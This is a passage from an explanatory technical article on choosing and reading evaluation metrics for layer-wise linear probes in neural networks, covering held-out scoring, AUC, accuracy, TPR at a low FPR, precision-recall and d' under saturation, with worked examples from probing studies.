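# Choosing and reading evaluation metrics for linear probes across the layers of a neural network

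## What a linear probe measures, and how one score per layer is obtained

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal state of a neural network to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true or whether a review is positive. Training the probe does not change the network. Each layer of the network works on the output of the one before, so researchers can fit a separate probe at every layer, score each probe on examples held back from its training, and plot the scores against depth. They interpret the resulting layer-wise curve as showing where in the network the labelled property becomes available. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on how they obtained the scores and which score they plotted.

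### Activations and the residual stream

For a given input, each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer has one activation for each token position. The usual place to probe is the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum:

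$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{attn}_k + \mathrm{mlp}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, the vector that the network looks up for the token. The other terms are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$: an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. A model with 32 such layers therefore has 33 places to probe, including the embedding. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) counts them this way. The embedding is a useful check because it depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. If every text in a dataset ends in a full stop, a probe on the last token's embedding can use at most the text's length. Any other information about the text that a probe finds at later layers must have come through attention.

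### Two ways to choose the direction

For a label with two values, the probe is

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each of the $d$ dimensions of the activation $h$, and $b$ is an offset. The probe score, or logit, is $w \cdot h + b$. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

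Logistic regression finds $w$ and $b$ by minimising the log loss, the average negative log probability that the probe assigns to the true label, usually with a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ that discourages large weights. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

The difference-of-means direction has no fitted weights. The researcher subtracts one class's mean activation from the other's, $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. This gives a score for every example but no probability, and it can separate the classes poorly because it ignores how widely each class spreads. Suppose the class means differ by 1 along each of two axes, and the variance within each class is 1 on the first axis and 100 on the second. Along the difference of means, $(1, 1)$, the means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is about 10, so the classes are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart. Dividing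 each component by its variance gives the direction $(1, 0.01)$, along which they are about one standard deviation apart.

That division is a simple case of the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that no direction separates two Gaussian classes with the same covariance better than this one, and that logistic regression tends toward the same direction when data are plentiful.

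The two methods can find very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that both separated the classes cleanly, yet the average absolute cosine between their directions across layers was 0.069, close to a right angle. A good score therefore does not identify a single direction as the one the network uses. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found difference-of-means probes about as accurate as logistic regression, including on data unlike the training set. Difference-of-means directions may also vary less with the training data. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), the agreement between directions from separate sets of topics was 0.79 for mean differences and 0.33 for probe weights, in English and for one of the models. That comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because it used the layers where mean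 differences agreed best.

### From texts to one score per layer

The experimenter first has to choose which vector represents the whole text. In a language model that reads from left to right, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text, so it is a common choice. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated the labels better than max pooling over all tokens, for both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three of their models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) instead fits a probe for every combination of layer and position near the end of the prompt. The experimenter has to use the same rule at every layer, or the curve of scores across layers will mix differences in depth with differences in position.

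The next step is to run all the texts through the network once and save the activations to disk. Fitting a probe takes many passes over the data, and reading from disk is much faster than running the network again. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports processing about 100 images a second when running the network and 6,000 a second when using stored activations. For 2,000 texts, 33 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the activations take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number.

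Truthfulness datasets often pair one question with several answers, so a random split into training and held-out data can put the same question on both sides and inflate the probe's score. *Inside-Out* (2025) filtered its 2,000 training questions so that no fact overlapped with the test set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) left whole types of scenario out of training. Many studies use stratified cross-validation. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for example, uses five folds with similar label proportions and holds out each fold once. Stratifying balances the labels but doesn't keep related items together, which requires assigning whole groups to folds. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) computes its curve from stratified folds and then checks it by leaving out one type of error at a time.

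Then the experimenter standardises each dimension to mean zero and variance one, using the training set's mean and standard deviation for new examples too. Without this step, the penalty would have little effect on dimensions with large values, because they need only small weights. Scales vary widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Layers of one network differ in scale too, so without standardisation the same penalty would constrain some layers more than others and change the curve for reasons unrelated to the label.

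The penalty has no standard value. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses $\lambda = 10$. The study of emergent misalignment uses $C = 1.0$, where $C$ multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so a larger $C$ means a weaker penalty. Software also varies in whether it sums or averages the loss, so the same quoted value can mean a different penalty strength. The penalty should be set by one rule across all layers of the curve, either a fixed value or a value chosen at each layer by the same search on validation data.

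The experimenter then fits one probe per layer and scores it on the held-out items. Choosing a best layer requires a third portion of data, because the highest of 32 scores is partly due to luck. *PRISM* (2026) picked its layers (18, 21 and 26 in three models) on a validation set separate from the final test data.

### Why the training score is useless

Activations in language models usually have thousands of dimensions, and a probing dataset often has fewer examples than that. A linear classifier can then fit any labels whatever. Thomas Cover proved the relevant theorem in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which means that every subset of $d$ or fewer points is linearly independent. The number of ways to split them into two classes that a hyperplane through the origin can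 separate is

$$C(n, d) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{i}$$

When $n$ is no larger than $d$, the sum covers a full row of Pascal's triangle and equals $2^{n-1}$, so $C(n,d) = 2^n$, which is the number of possible labellings. The offset $b$ extends this to $n = d + 1$. With 1,000 statements and 4,096 dimensions, an unpenalised probe can reach 100% training accuracy on the true labels, the reversed labels or labels chosen by coin flips, at any layer where the points are in general position. Training accuracy plotted across such layers would be a flat line at 100%.

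Having somewhat more examples than dimensions does not help much. At $n = 2d$, half of all labellings are separable; for four points in a plane, the formula gives 8 out of 16. In high dimensions, the separable fraction falls abruptly around $n = 2d$. By the approximation in Orhan's note, with 4,096 dimensions almost every labelling of 7,800 points is separable, but almost no labelling of 8,600 points is. Real activations are less spread out than random points, and if they all lie in a smaller subspace, the dimension of that subspace replaces $d$. A penalty will also keep the probe from fitting the training labels perfectly. Both soften the effect, but the training score still does not measure the layer.

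The difference of means can also overfit, even though computing it involves no optimization. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the coordinates are independent with variance 1. With $m$ examples in each class, the two class averages will still differ by a distance of about $\sqrt{2d/m}$ by chance, and the two classes of training examples will be that many standard deviations apart along the difference. For 4,096 dimensions and 500 examples per class, this is about four standard deviations, which looks like near-perfect separation, but the expected separation on new examples is zero.

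### Rising curves and curves that peak in the middle

Alain and Bengio named the linear probe and introduced its use for examining a network layer by layer. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once without disturbing anything. Others were using similar methods around the same time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

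Alain and Bengio mainly studied two image classifiers, each trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the probes predicted those same categories. In ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, the probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the raw input, 0.88 after the third block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. The error rose only once, by 0.01. Inception v3 showed the same smooth improvement, but some of its layers have hundreds of thousands of features, so each probe was given a random 1,000 of its layer's features to limit storage and overfitting. A probe therefore used a quarter of the features in a layer with 4,000, but only about 0.23% in a layer with 426,320. Alain and Bengio conceded that no fair solution was available.

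These curves rise with depth because a linear classifier can use more of the information about the label, not because the layers contain more of it. Each layer receives only the output of the previous one, so by the data processing inequality no layer can contain more information about the label than the raw pixels do. The rise is not very surprising in these networks, since the final layer is itself a linear classifier trained on the same categories.

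A language model's last layer is used to predict the next token, which is generally not what the probe predicts. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Sadeghi and Becker's sweep over ten depths is consistent with this. A layer chosen in advance at 44% of the depth came within 0.004 of the best layer's ROC AUC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

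Skean and colleagues attribute the mid-depth peak to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the pieces before it. Four vision transformers trained in other ways improved up to the last layer, while an autoregressive one, AIM, peaked in the middle. But AIM was the only autoregressive model in that comparison, and Skean and colleagues also report better results from intermediate layers in BERT, a text model that is not autoregressive, so the explanation seems incomplete. A drop at the end of a curve is normal for a language model and does not by itself mean that the information is lost.

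### Four claims that people rest on a curve

Researchers use layer-wise curves to support four different claims: that a probe can decode the label at a given layer, that decoding it is easy, that the network computed the property rather than receiving it in the input, and that the network uses the property. Each claim needs different evidence, but researchers often offer the same plot for all four.

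Decodability is the most modest claim. It requires a held-out score clearly above the floor, which is the score that a probe without information reaches under the same procedure. A low score does not show that the property is absent, because it may be present in a form no linear classifier can read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used probes to predict whether a model's answers would succeed. In one setting, a linear probe reached an ROC AUC of 0.64 and a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.76.

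How easily a probe can read the classes from a layer is a matter of degree, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) treats this ease as what distinguishes probing from ordinary classification. Two layers can give equal accuracy even though one holds the classes further apart or lets the probe reach that accuracy with far fewer examples. Evidence about ease comes from log loss, measures of class separation, and codelength, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits used in learning the probe. Control tasks also help, by training the probe on random labels to see how much it can memorise.

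To argue that the network built the property, one needs to know how well a probe would do without the network's training. In Alain and Bengio's smallest experiment, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, so a rising accuracy curve need not reflect anything learned. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the truth of statements is linearly separable in early to middle layers and less so later, and concludes that the model is determining truth at that stage. The curve alone is not enough to establish this, because the probes would also have to outperform probes trained on the input text and on an untrained copy of the model.

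The hardest claim to establish is that the network uses a property, and a probe's held-out score cannot establish it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those networks. Barez and colleagues accordingly consider comparing layers a proper use of probing and making causal claims an improper one. Testing whether the network uses a property requires intervening on the activation, either by changing it along the probe's direction or by removing that direction, and measuring the effect on the output.

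## Accuracy and ROC AUC: what each counts and what each ignores

At each layer, the probe scores held-out items that have the property (positives) and items that lack it (negatives), and a metric summarizes these scores as a single number. Accuracy is the fraction of items on the correct side of a threshold, while ROC AUC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with ties counted as half. The two metrics usually rank layers similarly, but they can disagree when the test data differ from the training data or when one class is rare, and both situations are common in probing.

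### Metrics that need a threshold

A probe predicts "positive" for every item whose score exceeds a threshold. Logistic regression has a natural threshold at a score of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A difference-of-means direction has no offset and so no natural threshold. The researcher has to choose one using the training data, such as the midpoint between the two class means.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives above it. If $\pi$ is the share of positives in the test set, then

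$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{FPR}), \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\mathrm{FPR})}{2}$$

Accuracy is the fraction of items that the probe gets right. Balanced accuracy is the fraction it would get right if the two classes were equally large. When 1% of the items are positive, a rule that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.990 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500 (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Performance metrics in machine learning*). The baseline for accuracy is therefore the share of the larger class. On a dataset in which 70% of the statements are true, a probe with 72% accuracy is only two percentage points better than always answering "true".

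### The ROC curve as a count of pairs

To avoid choosing a single threshold, we can plot TPR against FPR at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Both rates rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. The area under the curve is the ROC AUC, or AUC for short. An uninformative score gives a curve near the diagonal and an AUC of about 0.5. If every positive outscores every negative, the AUC is 1.

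The area is also a count of pairs. Suppose there are $P$ positives and $N$ negatives. Each time the threshold passes a positive, the curve moves up by $1/P$, and each time it passes a negative, the curve moves right by $1/N$. A move to the right adds a column to the area. The column's width is $1/N$, and its height is the share of positives that the threshold has already passed, which are the positives that outscore this negative. Adding up the columns gives

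$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{U}{PN}, \qquad U = \sum_{i \in \text{pos}} \sum_{j \in \text{neg}} \left[\mathbb{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of item $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $U$ is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group's values tend to be larger than another's. With many items, it is quicker to compute $U$ by ranking all the scores from lowest to highest and adding up the positives' ranks. If the sum is $R$, then $U = R - P(P+1)/2$.

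Suppose four positives have scores 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2, and four negatives have scores 0.1, −1.0, −1.5 and −2.0. Of the 16 positive-negative pairs, only −0.2 and 0.1 are in the wrong order, so AUC is 15/16 = 0.9375. Ranking all eight scores from lowest to highest gives the same count. The positives hold ranks 4, 6, 7 and 8, which add up to 25, and subtracting 10, the smallest possible sum of four ranks, leaves 15. At a threshold of 0, the same two items are misclassified, so accuracy is 75%.

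Multiplying all eight scores by 10 changes neither accuracy nor AUC. Adding 3 to every score doesn't change their order, so AUC stays at 0.9375. But every score is now above 0, so the probe classifies all eight items as positive and accuracy drops to 50%. Raising the three highest positive scores by 100 changes neither metric, although it moves the class means much further apart.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so no increasing transformation can change it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) illustrates this with a cancer-risk model whose AUC is 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would change the log loss but not the AUC, although even the highest-risk patients would then appear safe. AUC also doesn't measure how wide the gap between the classes is, which becomes a problem once many layers have an AUC near 1.

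It is best to compute AUC from the raw probe scores, because converting them to labels or probabilities can lose their order. If the researcher passes predicted labels to the AUC function, every positive–negative pair whose two items get the same label becomes a tie, and the result equals the balanced accuracy, which is 0.75 in the example. Probabilities are safer than labels, but in 32-bit arithmetic every score above about 17 rounds to a probability of exactly 1, which also creates ties.

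### When the threshold does not carry over

Something similar to adding 3 to every score can happen when a probe is applied to a new dataset. If the new texts are longer or have a different format, all their activations may shift along the probe's direction by a similar amount. The direction then still separates the classes, but the old threshold is in the wrong place.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a probe at each layer of a Llama model for each of 55 kinds of harmful content. On held-out items from the same source, mean accuracy was 0.89 in the residual stream. They then combined the 55 probes by taking the highest output and tested them on 100 harmful prompts from a different benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.60, and the probes tended to classify the mathematics problems correctly and miss the harmful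 prompts. Either a general shift in the scores or a direction that no longer ranks harmful prompts higher would produce this pattern. Accuracy cannot distinguish the two, but AUC on the same 200 scores could. An AUC near 0.9 would mean that only the threshold needed resetting, while one near 0.5 would mean that the direction no longer separated the harmful prompts from the mathematics problems.

AUC ignores uniform shifts in a probe's scores. This is an advantage when the claim is that a layer holds linearly decodable information about a label, because where the threshold falls depends on the training data as well as on the layer. It is a drawback when the claim is that the probe would work as a monitor on new text, because a monitor has to use a threshold fixed in advance.

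Pooling datasets before computing AUC can reveal a shift in scores between them that averaging their separate AUCs would hide. Suppose the eight scores above come from one dataset, and a second dataset has the same eight scores, each increased by 3. AUC is 0.9375 within each dataset but only about 0.79 over all 16 items, because several negatives in the second dataset outscore positives in the first.

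Cross-validation can create the same effect. Each fold has its own probe with its own offset and scale, so pooling the scores from all folds can lower AUC even if every probe ranks the examples in its own fold well. For a layer-wise curve, it is better to compute AUC within each fold and then average the results.

### AUC below 0.5 and what folding hides

An AUC below 0.5 means that negatives tend to outscore positives. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a clear case in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which examined whether six open-weight models (7 to 49 billion parameters) internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. At each layer, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator. They then scored 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with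 ten different samples. Computing AUC required no further choices, but accuracy needed a threshold. They chose the one that maximised TPR − FPR (Youden's J) on user prompts and two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

In all six models, the best layer had an AUC above 0.7, and accuracy closely followed AUC across layers. Nemotron3-49B was unusual in that its AUC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards. When Heidari and colleagues instead averaged the score over all prompt tokens, its AUC was about 0.3 from the middle layers onward, and its accuracy was also below chance.

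The direction separates the two sets of prompts, but with its sign reversed, so it places MASK prompts on the side of ordinary use. A misplaced threshold cannot explain this. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy falls below 50% only where FPR exceeds TPR, which never happens if the ROC curve stays above the diagonal. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. With 100 items in each class, the AUC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.3 is about five standard deviations below 0.5.

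Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. This is evidence that the direction, in this model and with this averaging, does not represent being tested. MASK prompts are test prompts, so such a representation should place them on the same side as prompts from the other benchmarks. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic, style and length, and any of these could produce a separation with either sign.

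Some studies report a folded AUC, the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. Folding turns 0.3 into 0.7, which makes Nemotron's middle layers look like a success. It can also distort the shape of a curve. If AUC declines steadily from 0.7 to 0.3 across the layers, the folded curve falls to 0.5 and then rises back to 0.7. A reader would probably conclude that the information disappears and then returns, when the direction gradually reverses.

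Folding also raises the average score of a random direction, which would otherwise be as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, calls folded AUC "effective AUROC" and uses it for directions found without labels. One random direction in each of 12 models scored between 0.54 and 0.74, averaging 0.64. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts, so sampling noise would explain only about 0.01 of the excess over 0.5. The rest is presumably because the two sets of prompts differ in so many ways that most directions separate them somewhat, in one orientation or the other.

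Folding the AUC (reporting the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC) is reasonable when a method finds a direction without labels, because its sign is arbitrary. Even then, the researcher should choose the sign on validation data and keep it for the test. For a supervised probe, training on labels already sets the sign, so the AUC should not be folded.

### The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate

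AUC averages the true-positive rate (TPR) over all false-positive rates (FPRs), but a monitor that flags a tenth of harmless text is often useless. A common alternative is the TPR at a 1% FPR, which is the share of positives that score above a threshold exceeded by only 1% of negatives. An uninformative score has a TPR of 1% at that threshold. This metric can be very low even when AUC is high, because FPRs below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC plot's area. A probe could catch no positives in that range and still have an AUC of 0.99.

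Llorente-Saguer reports both metrics for 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models come from four families, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" version, whose weights have been edited to remove the direction that drives refusals. The probes score how harmful a prompt's intent is. One probe direction is the difference of means from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The other starts from that direction and adjusts it to maximise a smooth approximation of AUC.

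| Model | Mean difference: AUC | Mean difference: TPR at 1% FPR | Optimised: AUC | Optimised: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.974 | 0.657 | 0.987 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | 0.975 | 0.654 | 0.988 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 abliterated | 0.961 | 0.530 | 0.981 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3.5 base | 0.987 | 0.833 | 0.987 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3.5 instruct | 0.964 | 0.642 | 0.979 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3.5 abliterated | 0.958 | 0.575 | 0.974 | 0.754 |
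| Llama-3.2 base | 0.974 | 0.676 | 0.980 | 0.819 |
| Llama-3.2 instruct | 0.988 | 0.857 | 0.988 | 0.857 |
| Llama-3.2 abliterated | 0.989 | 0.869 | 0.991 | 0.894 |
| Gemma-3 base | 0.969 | 0.708 | 0.970 | 0.713 |
| Gemma-3 instruct | 0.979 | 0.760 | 0.981 | 0.766 |
| Gemma-3 abliterated | 0.977 | 0.718 | 0.980 | 0.742 |

For the mean difference, AUC varies by only 0.031 across the models, while the TPR at 1% FPR varies by 0.339. Optimising the direction raises the average AUC from 0.975 to 0.982 and the average TPR from 0.706 to 0.797. ShieldGemma, a larger system with 9 billion parameters built as a safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.939 on the same prompts but caught only 30% of the harmful ones at a 1% FPR.

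TPR at 1% FPR is noisy because only a few prompts determine the threshold. With 750 benign prompts, 1% is seven or eight. For the optimised direction in the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the 95% interval for AUC runs from 0.975 to 0.986, but the interval for TPR runs from 0.455 to 0.840. That model's AUC is slightly higher than the Llama-3.2 base model's and its TPR is 0.1 lower, but with intervals this wide, the two metrics may rank the models differently only by chance. A test set with fewer than 100 negatives cannot measure a 1% FPR, because a single false positive exceeds it.

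### Rare positives and the precision–recall dispute

Even a 1% FPR can mean mostly false alarms if positives are rare. What matters to someone who reads the alarms is precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a probe with a TPR of 0.8 at a 1% FPR has a precision of about 7%. AUC does not reflect this, because TPR and FPR are each computed within one class, so neither depends on the class ratio.

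The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for TPR. The area under it is usually summarized by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values obtained by setting the threshold at each positive's score. Random scores give an average precision of about the share of positives in the test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares a test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives with one that has the same positives and 1,900 negatives. The ROC curve does not change, but average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463. At a TPR of 68% and an FPR of 4%, precision falls from 94.4% to 47.2%.

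Many researchers conclude that precision–recall area should replace AUC whenever classes are unequal. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They prove that both areas can be written as averages over the scores $t$ of the positives:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(s > t)}\right]$$

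AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, and $P(s > t)$ is the share of all items that score above $t$. This share is small for high $t$, so dividing by it gives extra weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, whereas AUC weights all false positives equally. This difference remains even when the classes are balanced.

If a probe ranks four positives above four negatives, moving one negative to the top puts four of the 16 positive-negative pairs in the wrong order and lowers AUC from 1 to 0.75. Moving one positive to the bottom instead also misorders four pairs, so AUC is the same. Average precision is 0.68 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

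McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for comparing models when no particular use is specified or when missed positives are a serious problem. They recommend precision–recall area when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top of the ranking leads to action, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive tests. They also warn about using precision–recall area on data that mix groups with different shares of positives. In their simulations, choosing models by this metric mainly improved the ranking within the group with more positives. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives. In probing datasets that combine several topics, precision–recall area might likewise favour a layer that works well only for the topic with the most positives.

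*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani et al., 2024) supports the case for AUC with simulations that kept the score distributions fixed and varied the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:99. AUC stayed constant while precision–recall area changed drastically, and neither subtracting its floor nor dividing by it removed the dependence on the ratio. The paper also addresses an older objection, that two classifiers can have the same AUC although one is much better at the top of the ranking. Restricting the area to FPRs below 0.1 distinguishes two such classifiers, and this partial AUC still does not depend on the class ratio.

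The advice to prefer precision–recall area persists. *VAE-Inf* (2026) says that AUC can be misleading under severe imbalance because the many negatives may dominate it. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUC because a small FPR among very many negatives can still produce many false positives. That is true, and it is a reason to measure precision at the threshold someone will use, but it does not show that AUC misjudges the ranking. The paper also rejects precision–recall area because it aims to cap the share of false detections. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on early cancer detection, also says that neither area alone reflects the burden of false alarms.

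For layer-wise curves, AUC is usually the better default. Researchers often choose the class ratio in a probing dataset themselves, and precision–recall area would change with that ratio even if the layers stayed the same. If the probe is meant to detect something rare, the researcher can add the TPR at a low FPR and the precision at the expected share of positives. Anyone who plots precision–recall area should name the software used to compute it. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* tested ten popular tools and found that their values ranked classifiers differently.

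## When the curve sits at the ceiling: measure separation instead of rank

AUC works well for comparing layers until most of them score close to 1. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, fitted probes at every block of three chat models to tell true answers from false ones. On TruthfulQA, which pairs correct answers with plausible wrong ones, the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B peaked at block 13 of 32, with an AUC of 0.914. On simple generated statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols, it peaked at block 32. This second peak means little because the AUC reached 1.000 at several late blocks, and Aiersilan calls the choice among such blocks arbitrary.

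A metric saturates when real differences between layers barely change it. AUC saturates because once every positive example scores higher than every negative one, moving the two classes further apart doesn't change it. The distance between the classes, measured in units of their spread, has no upper limit.

### How AUC, accuracy and detection rate depend on separation

Suppose the probe scores of each class follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu_1$ for positives and $\mu_0$ for negatives and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The standardised separation is

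$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}$$

The name, pronounced "d-prime", comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise.

Now draw one positive and one negative at random. The difference between their scores is also normal, with mean $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

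where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If the classes are equally large, the best threshold for accuracy lies halfway between the means, $d'/2$ standard deviations from each, and the accuracy there is $\Phi(d'/2)$. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean. The positives' mean is then $d' - 2.33$ standard deviations above the threshold, and the true-positive rate is $\Phi(d' - 2.33)$.

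| $d'$ | AUC | Best accuracy | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

AUC flattens before accuracy or the true-positive rate does. Going from $d' = 3$ to $d' = 4$ adds 0.20 to the true-positive rate and 0.04 to accuracy, but only 0.015 to AUC. On a plot that runs from 0.5 to 1, all AUC values for $d' \geq 3$ fall in the top 3–4% of the axis. An item just on the wrong side of the threshold counts as a full error for accuracy, but it is still ranked correctly against nearly every item of the other class, so it barely lowers AUC. At $d' = 3$ the probe misclassifies 6.7% of items but misorders only 1.7% of positive–negative pairs.

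Accuracy has more room left than AUC, but it also changes with the threshold. Aiersilan's linear probe for Llama had an AUC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.933 on the simple statements. Under the formulas above, an AUC that high corresponds to an accuracy of at least 0.99, so most of the shortfall probably comes from a badly placed threshold.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves the normal model's AUC formula and checks it on language models. The measured AUCs mostly lie on the predicted curve, with no parameters fitted. The formula did worse in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which applied it to arbitrary directions. It predicted a mean AUC of 0.570, but the observed mean was 0.599. It also failed to order the models by AUC, which stayed between 0.593 and 0.605 even though the quantity that should have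 determined it varied by a factor of 8.2.

### What a finite test set can resolve

With 50 positives and 50 negatives there are 2,500 pairs, so AUC changes in steps of 0.0004. If one pair is in the wrong order, AUC is 0.9996, the highest value below 1, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 4.7. If two pairs are in the wrong order, AUC is 0.9992 and $d'$ drops to about 4.5. If every pair is in the right order, AUC is exactly 1 and the formula gives an infinite $d'$.

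In a test set with 50 items per class, a layer whose true $d'$ is 5 misorders half a pair on average. Most test sets of this size would therefore give it an AUC of 1, the same as a layer whose $d'$ is 10. The largest finite $d'$ that can be computed from AUC rises slowly with more data, reaching about 6.7 with 1,000 items per class. An AUC of 1 converts to an infinite $d'$. Some software avoids this by counting half a pair as misordered, but with 50 items per class this gives every perfect layer a $d'$ of 5.0, which reflects only the size of the test set.

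Below this limit, AUC is more informative than its flat curve suggests, because its sampling noise also shrinks near 1. With 50 items per class and a true $d'$ of 3, converting AUC back into $d'$ gives a standard error of about 0.34, while computing $d'$ directly from means and variances gives about 0.29. At a true $d'$ of 4, the standard errors are about 0.53 and 0.35. So for AUCs up to about 0.98, switching to $d'$ mainly makes the curve easier to read. Above 0.99, it also makes the estimate noticeably more precise, provided the scores are close to normal.

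### Probes that separate everything

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) gives a clear case of saturation. It uses linear probes to study how OpenCoder-1.5B, a 24-layer language model for code, represents Python constructs such as the `for` loop. For each construct, Wilam generated one set of prompts with the token in its grammatical role and another with the same token elsewhere, for instance in a string, a comment or a name. Wilam then trained a linear probe to separate the two sets using one layer's activation at the construct's first token. The prompts for each construct came from eight basic code shapes, and cross-validation held out whole shapes so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a shape from its training data. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an accuracy of 0.50.

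For 164 constructs, Wilam fitted probes to the residual stream of the untrained model and of three checkpoints saved during training:

| Tokens seen in training | Median accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.999 | 14.8 |

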